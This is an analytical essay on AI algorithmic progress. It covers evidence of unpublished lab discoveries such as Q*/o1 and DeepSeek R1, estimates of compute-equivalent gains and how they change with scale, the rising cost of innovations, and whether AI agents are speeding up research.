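Papers can also show when a company did earlier work. DeepMind's paper on Gopher appeared in December 2021, but a passage on energy use dates the training run to November and December 2020. DeepMind therefore had the model for about a year before publishing anything about it. Nobody had a reason to misstate the training dates. Papers are less reliable on who first had an idea, because the people writing them want the credit.

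The credibility of a staff member's statement depends partly on what the speaker gains from it. Employees who say their company knew of an idea years ago gain credit and risk little, so their claims are weaker evidence than those of employees who say a rival found it independently. Press reports that rely on unnamed sources are weaker still, because the sources may have misunderstood the work or have motives that readers can't judge. Anonymous social media accounts have also posed as OpenAI insiders, and some of their supposed leaks went viral.

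The weakest method is to infer from a model's good performance that the company had an unpublished idea, since a good result can have other causes, such as the extra books in Gopher's training data.

### From Q* to R1

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had sent the company's board a letter about a project called Q*. According to unnamed sources, the model solved only grade-school mathematics problems, but its results made the researchers optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry, and one source compared its method to STaR, a 2022 method in which a model learns from its own correct solutions. OpenAI released the o1 preview two months later.

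o1's release makes the earlier reports more credible, because their sources had described a reasoning project before the public saw one. But it doesn't show that OpenAI had o1's method in November 2023. In May 2023 the company had published a paper on scoring each step of a solution, and that approach could have produced good results on grade-school problems. If Q* was an early form of o1, OpenAI found the method within 15 months of finishing GPT-4 and kept it private for almost ten months before the preview.

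DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI did. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. His statement is good evidence of independent discovery because he knew OpenAI's method and was crediting a competitor. It also confirms that OpenAI had those ideas first, though Chen gave no dates and did not say which ideas DeepSeek had missed.

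The same week, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. This accusation seems to conflict with Chen's remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details, as Fortune (2025) noted. If DeepSeek had mostly copied o1, its quick success would be weak evidence of how easy the idea was to find.

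DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the computer scientist Huan Sun calls this rebuttal as convincing as any publication could offer. In the same article, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face says he can't be completely sure, but thinks other laboratories' replications show that the training method works well enough without such examples. OpenAI's two statements are also compatible, because DeepSeek's base model could have learned from ChatGPT's text while its researchers worked out the reinforcement learning themselves.

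Even if DeepSeek's researchers made the discovery independently, they had help. They knew from o1 that some form of reinforcement learning worked, and they could build on years of published research. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave that research much of the credit.

### What companies now hold back

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Such an embargo makes an idea seem to have been discovered six months later than it was, and a known idea can look undiscovered if the paper never appears. The sources were unnamed, but several described the same policy.

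Companies' unpublished knowledge matters more for recent ideas than for the older cases. DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction in March 2022, although this showed every competitor how to use compute better.

More direct evidence of secrecy comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff study how much AI was speeding up its research. They worked there for eleven weeks in 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data that included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute spent on each, and forecasts for a future model.

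Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Some items were hard to describe without revealing their contents. Anthropic had also written public and private versions of its August risk report, and METR consulted the private one for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

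Anthropic therefore has unpublished information that it thinks would help its competitors. Some of it may be cheap ideas, but a competitor could also learn a lot from how Anthropic divides its compute or which expensive experiments failed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could produce the dated documents that nearly every case here lacks.

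Anthropic was more specific about the unusually large gains in Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it withheld the details. If that is accurate, Anthropic's researchers had found at least one substantial improvement that the company had not published. Anthropic had a reason to emphasize human work, though, because gains produced by AI would have raised more concern about safety.

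OpenAI and Anthropic have since published graphs of their pretraining loss over time, with OpenAI's going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. The graphs help date improvements in the models, but an idea can be much older than the model that uses it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years and then applied its accumulated improvements together. The account is second-hand, and gw offers this explanation only as the simplest hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, some of the ideas behind a sudden drop in loss in 2026 dated from 2024.

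### One speed-up at two companies

In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist compared how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The comparison shows that this acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier pace until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

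Each company sped up once. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, which would have made progress four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both accelerations had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted about a year after OpenAI.

METR explains Anthropic's acceleration differently. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI helping with the research, though METR thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also sees AI as the main cause, but had not read the redacted evidence.

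Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI tools caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, similar tools should have had a visible effect at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's own figures, its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This counts against METR's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because researchers could be running better experiments instead of more of them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI labour explains much of the faster progress, but that some of it came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

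nostalgebraist's explanation has a problem with its dates. DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025 and Anthropic released a model that could reason at length the next month, well before its progress accelerated. By the end of the year, nearly every major laboratory had reasoning models, as Willison (2025), in *2025*, recounts. So Anthropic cannot have been waiting to learn the basic idea. It may have needed most of a year to find out how to use it at scale, or to get enough chips. The acceleration at OpenAI may not have had a single cause either, since Epoch AI points out that developers started using more compute for answers and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

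Later data could help decide between the explanations. A single improvement in method should raise the pace once and leave it there, while AI that helps build better AI should keep raising it. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since Anthropic's acceleration, but the data are sparse and cover only about a year.

### How much performance belongs to one company

If companies had large private advantages that lasted for years, their models should regularly do better than others trained with the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this pattern in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, into four parts:

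score = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of company + remainder

The score is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, adjusted for guessing. Company effects explained 14–18% of the differences between models. Among the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80–90% of performance, largely because the compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold.

A company's effect can also be expressed as a saving in compute. Ten times the compute raises the score by 0.789 on this scale, so DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 is equivalent to using 10^(0.282 ÷ 0.789), or 2.3, times as much compute as a typical small developer. Microsoft's effect is equivalent to using 60 times as much. But much of that probably reflects the Phi models' synthetic training text, and the study doesn't count what it took to produce that text. Microsoft also published that approach, so an advantage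 specific to one company isn't necessarily a secret.

The study is least informative about the companies most likely to have secrets. For OpenAI, the same calculation gives a factor of about 10, but the standard error is so large that the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to more than 500. The compute figures for large closed models are also estimates made by outsiders.

The analysis by Mertens and colleagues could also miss a private idea that gave a company an advantage for only a year. They assign each company one fixed effect for the whole period, so a temporary lead would mostly be counted as unexplained variation. That variation is large. Even after they allowed for compute, company and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The main analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, the best-documented example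 of a private lead. With those models included, compute explains less of the progress among the top models, though still more than any other factor.

The leads companies gain from unpublished ideas seem to be short. Openly available models often match the best closed ones in less than a year, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). That is only a rough guide to how long an idea stays secret, because a rival can reach the same performance by another method.

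### Which ideas companies already had

| Idea | Earlier private knowledge | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla correction | Shown only for DeepMind, while it did the study; unsupported elsewhere | Other developers kept training oversized models |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Unsupported | Hobbyists discussed it openly in 2020 |
| DPO | Unsupported | OpenAI described using PPO for InstructGPT |
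| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Shown before the o1 preview; likely by November 2023 | Chen's statement, the Q* reports and o1 itself |
| FlashAttention | Unsupported | Nvidia's similar code was public |
| Muon | Unsupported | Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were using AdamW or close relatives |
| 8-bit training, as in DeepSeek-V3 | Likely | SemiAnalysis reported that leading American labs already used it |

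"Unsupported" is stronger evidence against private knowledge in some rows than in others. A company that had privately corrected the split between model size and data would have released models with a different ratio of the two, and for several years developers published the sizes and token counts that would have revealed it. A private version of DPO would have been almost impossible to detect, since a finished model doesn't show which formula was used to train it. The same is true of any private use of Muon at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

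Counting unpublished work changes the estimated discovery lag most for reasoning models. If Q* already used the essential method, the lag from the end of GPT-4's training falls from 25 months to 15 or fewer. Secrecy explains none of the known delay for chain-of-thought prompting, because the trick was public from the start.

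## How large the gains were, and how they change with scale

A twenty-month delay matters much more if the idea saves 90% of the compute than if it saves 10%. Testing Christiano's view also requires knowing how large the gains were, because he expected gains above a factor of four to become surprising. A single figure can be misleading, because the same idea may save almost no compute in a small training run but most of it in a large one.

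### A gain that depends on compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function, *f*. If an old training method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, the new method reaches the same level with

*C* / *f*(*C*)

A value of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute. People usually quote the value of *f* at a single amount of compute.

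Suppose two methods reach the same loss with 10¹⁸ FLOP. With more compute, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as compute to the power −0.05 with the old method and −0.06 with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

*f*(*C*) = (*C* / 10¹⁸)^(1/6)

At 10¹² FLOP the gain is 0.1, which means the old method is ten times as efficient. The two methods are equally efficient at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the gain is 1, and the gain reaches 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A researcher who tested the idea with 10¹⁸ FLOP would have had no reason to keep it, although it saves nine-tenths of the compute at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the two powers were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale, and a small test would measure it correctly.

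### Large gains on particular tests

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from techniques that developers apply after pretraining by comparing pairs of models in published results. If a small model with a technique beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and questions about time, so the gain on those tests is more than 20.

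Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Adapting the model typically cost less than 1% of its original training, though some techniques make every answer much more expensive:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and time | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
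| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
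| The same text, plus a majority vote | Over 6 on science tests, over 2,000 on mathematics | About 10% | Over 16 times for science, over 64 for mathematics |

The cost figures exclude researchers' labour. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. InstructGPT's training improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, but it brought no gain on many standard language tests. More pretraining usually improves a model on nearly everything. A technique that matches a 20-fold increase in pretraining compute only on mathematics is therefore less useful overall than the increase itself.

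Gains also don't multiply when techniques fix the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 40 problems out of 100, and each of two techniques fixes 20 of them. If both fix the same 20, using them together is no better than using one.

Epoch AI cites an estimate of a roughly tenfold gain for the first reasoning models, again on particular tests, in this case difficult science questions and competition mathematics. Since 2020, the gains that clearly exceed Christiano's factor of four have mostly come from prompting and post-training. They count against his view to the extent that people value the abilities those tests measure. People surely value instruction-following a lot, since ChatGPT's success depended on it.

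### Combined changes that fell short of their product

Pretraining is easier to study because loss measures the same thing before and after a change. A 2024 study of hundreds of published models estimated that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which ideas produced this gain.

The first ablations changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculations instead of after them reduced that compute the most, by a factor of 1.87. Using the AdamW optimizer instead of a simpler one reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer formula inside each layer by 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the updates during training changed the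 result by less than 5%.

Multiplying such figures greatly overstated their combined effect. Four changes that developers had made since 2017 should together have given a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold. The team also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design that reads text one token at a time and was widely used for language before transformers. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

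Gundlach and colleagues explain this by imagining a modern car with a Ford Model T engine. The engine might run worse than it did in the Model T, because the other parts suit a different engine. Swapping one part at a time would therefore exaggerate how much each part had improved.

The team did not test mixtures of experts, better training data or better ways of dividing text into tokens. Published estimates put the gains from these at factors of about 2, 3 and 1.6, respectively. Multiplying these factors by 7.9 gives about 76, which still leaves a factor of about 290 between the small experiments and the estimate of 22,000.

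### Two changes that grew with scale

Most of that difference could come from gains that increase with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Their curves imply a gain of about 77-fold when extended to the larger training runs of 2017. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts a transformer's reducible loss by about 19% but an LSTM's by only 14%, and this difference compounds. Changes to transformers since 2017 have had almost no effect on how quickly loss falls with compute.

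The Chinchilla correction also became more valuable with scale, because the 2020 rule strayed further from the best split as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues combined all these gains for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
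| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain. The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on this scale.

The figure for the Chinchilla correction is probably too high because it uses the flawed values in DeepMind's paper. The same calculation gives about 2.4 with the corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, though the two changes still account for about 88% of the total. The calculation also assumes that developers followed each rule exactly, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

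Progress has been much slower for someone with a small budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods brought a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, would have brought a 32-fold gain over ten years.

If this account is right, an idea can help little when it first becomes possible to try, but a great deal by the time people think it should have been found sooner. This supports Christiano's remark that scaling creates new easy gains. But the transformer, the largest gain, was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in these tiny models, so a test at that scale would have revealed its benefit while understating it.

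Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." In one set of tests, for example, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models got larger.

### Extrapolating from tiny models

Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight of Nvidia's older V100 chips. Their total of 3,360 applies to a run with roughly 100,000 times as much compute as their largest LSTM run. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the rate of improvement into a large error in the total.

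They tested this by changing the difference between the two rates by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the earlier estimate of 22,000, so the study doesn't show that estimate was wrong. The conclusion that two changes supply most of the gain is more secure, because it held in every version they tried.

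The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might have narrowed the gap. The study also included no experiments on training data or post-training, where developers have invested heavily.

### Why yearly estimates differ so much

The 2024 study's figure of 22,000 works out to a gain of about 2.8 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 to about 2.1 times. Other researchers have reported much higher rates, partly because they measured something else.

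Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly gain from compute alone, the natural logarithm of compute would have to rise by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

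The sixfold figure depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The less compute seems to help, the more of the progress the calculation attributes to methods. Ho and colleagues also assume that gains are the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

Aaron Scher, whose 2025 results Epoch AI summarises, instead measured how much less compute developers needed each year to match levels of capability that models had already reached. The median was a 16-fold reduction a year. Scher's own best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

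Catching up is probably easier than leading, because a later developer knows the level is reachable and can train on the first model's outputs. The method also gives absurd results when it compares only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

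Byrnes estimates a far smaller gain from better algorithms and checks the estimate against nanochat. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of about 590, or 2.5 a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper computing. If chips improved at the pace of Moore's law, about 1.4 times a year, then better algorithms, better data and faster code together account for only a factor of 1.8 a year.

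Comparing nanochat with GPT-2 is a good check on progress in small models because the two programs do the same job. But the comparison mostly leaves out the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important, because GPT-2 was already a transformer and the Chinchilla correction matters little at its size.

| Estimate | Factor per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Compute for a given loss, counting only the changes they could identify |
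| Nanochat | 2.5 | Dollars needed to match GPT-2, including cheaper chips |
| The 2024 study | 2.8 | Compute for a given level of performance in pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Compute for a given capability, judged from the leading models |
| Scher | 16 | Compute to match a level that another model has already reached |

An article in Epoch AI's newsletter compares such estimates, and its writer's own best guess is a factor of about 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The article also gives a reason to doubt such a high rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year would imply a roughly million-fold gain, but their designs don't differ enough to explain that.

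Better data probably accounts for much of the difference. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text suited to the tasks they care about. Data cannot easily explain everything, because some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude models trained on other models' outputs. But if data is the main cause, much of what people call algorithmic progress was not cheap, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

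### How one company could get two answers

Even a company that knows everything about its own models has to choose how to measure their improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so by this measure the gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

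The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain is a factor of 2.5. Only the first calculation includes the extra benefit that the new methods bring in a larger run.

Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve their own software could cause explosive progress without many more chips. The second calculation is the relevant one for that question, because compute would stay almost constant. Davidson guesses that companies compare models every few months, so compute grows little between measurements and the first calculation overstates the gain only slightly, but the error could be large over several years. In another invented example, mixture of experts has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

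The second calculation is also a fairer way to judge missed opportunities, because it shows what an idea was worth to someone who could have used it at the time, before years of scaling made it more valuable.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the design. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so its yearly growth is zero. A high measured rate of progress therefore doesn't prove that people are still finding new ideas.

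### Recent gains from modest training runs

If most efficiency gains came from using a few old ideas at larger scale, progress should slow when training runs stop growing. Anthropic's recent models are an important test of this prediction. Some of the 2026 Claude models that stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the state of the art. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years.

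Ho and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better methods and data would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year with no extra compute. By these figures, methods and data accounted for a little over half of the progress.

The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute could also have grown several-fold from one model to the next while staying below that level. Anthropic may not be typical, either. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

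The research behind a modest training run can also be expensive. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at most $560 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume, or about 6% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving users, but some pays for experiments that find better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

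## Whether cheap discoveries are becoming rarer

Anthropic kept most of its training runs modest in 2026 while spending heavily on research. If each better method takes more experiments to find than the last, ideas as cheap as chain-of-thought prompting should be getting rarer. Christiano's view implies the same for a crowded field. Nobody has published a yearly count of such ideas. The closest substitute is a list of what researchers spent on methods that large developers later used.

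### What 36 innovations took to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, compiled such a list to find out whether limits on compute would slow research. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The list has 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for every model the researchers trained for the original paper. The last column below converts some of the results into dollars at the prices Denain and Wu assume.

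| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original paper | Cost at recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Builds tokens from common sequences of letters | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | $11–$51 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | $48–$225 |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | $21–$99 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Rescales the signals inside a model | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $165–$770 |
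| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory that training needs among many chips | Negligible | Negligible, but on hardware equal to about 50 H100 chips |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $750–$3,500 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. They include faster ways of calculating the same result, which researchers can test with a few training steps, though some of these tests need many chips at once. About half of the 36 took no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips.

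The share under the GPT-2 limit is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers published byte-pair encoding, the transformer and AdamW before GPT-2 existed, when few experiments used nearly that much compute. The trend over time is more useful. Compute grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) among innovations that took more than a negligible amount. Computing per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so the price of these experiments almost doubled annually. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million at the same prices.

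The compute used in developers' largest training runs grew about as fast as the compute needed for an innovation. It rose roughly 2.6-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. By this rough comparison, which covers a later period than most of Barnett's data, an innovation still needs about the same fraction of a flagship run's compute. A university group would see cheap ideas disappearing, while a large company would see little change.

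Barnett also measured the compute researchers used, which can be far more than they needed. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments used about 180 times as much compute as Porian and colleagues later used on the same question, though Porian's team already knew the answer. Compute per innovation rose with the hardware available to researchers, so some of the growth may come from richer laboratories running bigger experiments because they had the hardware.

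Barnett's figures also make innovations look cheaper than they were, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea, and most later tests on larger models. The list excludes methods that only closed companies use, and it doesn't measure how much each innovation helped. The most serious omission here is post-training. The list leaves out chain-of-thought prompting, DPO and R1-Zero's simple reward, so pretraining could be getting more expensive to improve while researchers keep finding cheap ideas elsewhere.

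### Why ideas get harder to find in other fields

Economists have measured a similar trend over much longer periods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of industries from agriculture to semiconductors by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. These industries needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady percentage rate.

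A simple model shows why. Let *A* be the efficiency of current methods and *L* the amount of research effort. Suppose the improvement made each year is proportional to

*L* × *A*^ε

The exponent ε measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. Dividing by *A* gives its percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *L* × *A*^(ε − 1). If ε is 1, constant effort produces a constant growth rate. If ε is 0.5, then once methods are four times as efficient, the same effort improves them half as fast, and researchers must double their effort to keep the old pace. In the industries Bloom studied, ε is well below 1, and Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found the same for software and AI algorithms.

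The NanoGPT speedrun shows the same slowdown on a fixed task. Contestants made training 15 times as fast between May 2024 and January 2025, but only about 2.1 times as fast over the next 14 months. They started with ideas that others had already published, and those ran out.

But the field as a whole keeps changing, unlike a fixed task. As Christiano observed, scaling creates new easy gains, and new abilities such as long reasoning give researchers new places to look for them. Bloom's result also concerns the average amount of research behind a given improvement, which can rise for decades even if someone occasionally finds a large gain for a few dollars.

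AI also differs from agriculture in that better AI can help find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a second loop to the model, in which better methods produce more capable AI, which speeds up research. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9%, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. By that estimate, AI slows the exhaustion of ideas but doesn't yet overcome it. They also see signs that the percentage is rising.

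### Why proving an idea costs more than having it

Researchers at AI companies have many ideas that look good in small tests, but it is hard to find out which ones still work in a large model. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, used the speedrun to try out ideas quickly. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that many changes that improved tiny models did not improve big ones. In some tests, Muon's advantage over AdamW also shrank as models got larger.

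Small tests can also hide the value of a good idea. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory that attention needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so the benefit was hard to see. It became important once models grew, and Google used it in PaLM.

These errors shift spending from small experiments to larger tests. Suppose a company tries 1,000 ideas at $1,300 each, and 50 look promising. It then tests each of those with 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute, for $560,000, and five hold up. The company has spent $1.3 million on the first round and $28 million on the second, or almost $6 million per success. The small experiments account for less than 5% of the total. DeepSeek's $400,000 test of 8-bit arithmetic was one of the larger kind.

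If the large tests have to grow with the final model, each proven idea costs more even when new ideas are no harder to think of. This could explain part of the growth that Barnett measured. This explanation applies less to prompting and post-training, where researchers can test an idea directly on an existing model.

Magic's results suggest that large reductions in compute were still possible in 2026. The company says it matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model on held-out text with about a fiftieth of the compute, in a run that cost around $500,000. Magic prepared its training data mainly for programming and AI research, and the reduction varied from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 120-fold on computer science papers. Magic is also looking for investors and staff, so it has good reason to publish its most favourable comparisons. But even a tenfold reduction would be much larger than Christiano's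 factor of four.

Magic attributes the saving to tens of changes in the model's design, optimizer, training objective and data. If there were 30 changes and their savings compounded fully, each would need to save only about 12% to reach a factor of 50. Christiano expects this kind of progress, although the total is larger than his remarks would suggest for a small company competing with much richer ones. The $500,000 covers a training run but not the work of finding the changes.

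### AI agents as searchers

Agents can write and run experiments without a person watching each one, so they could test many ideas that no researcher would have had time for. If researchers' attention was the main limit on cheap discoveries, as it seems to have been for chain-of-thought prompting, agents should find many that people missed.

Public records showed little sign by August 2026 that AI agents had sped up the discovery of more efficient algorithms. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on the pace of public discoveries, compared several fields before and after agents became capable. It found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of more efficient algorithms, which included the NanoGPT speedrun, a chess program and a commercial program for planning problems. People and agents were, however, finding security flaws in software much faster. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program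 for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, at least 15 of which involved AI.

AI had made five credited contributions to the speedrun, which together accounted for a small share of its progress. An AI system from the company Hiverge did better in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the record by about 23%. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made it 0.6% faster.

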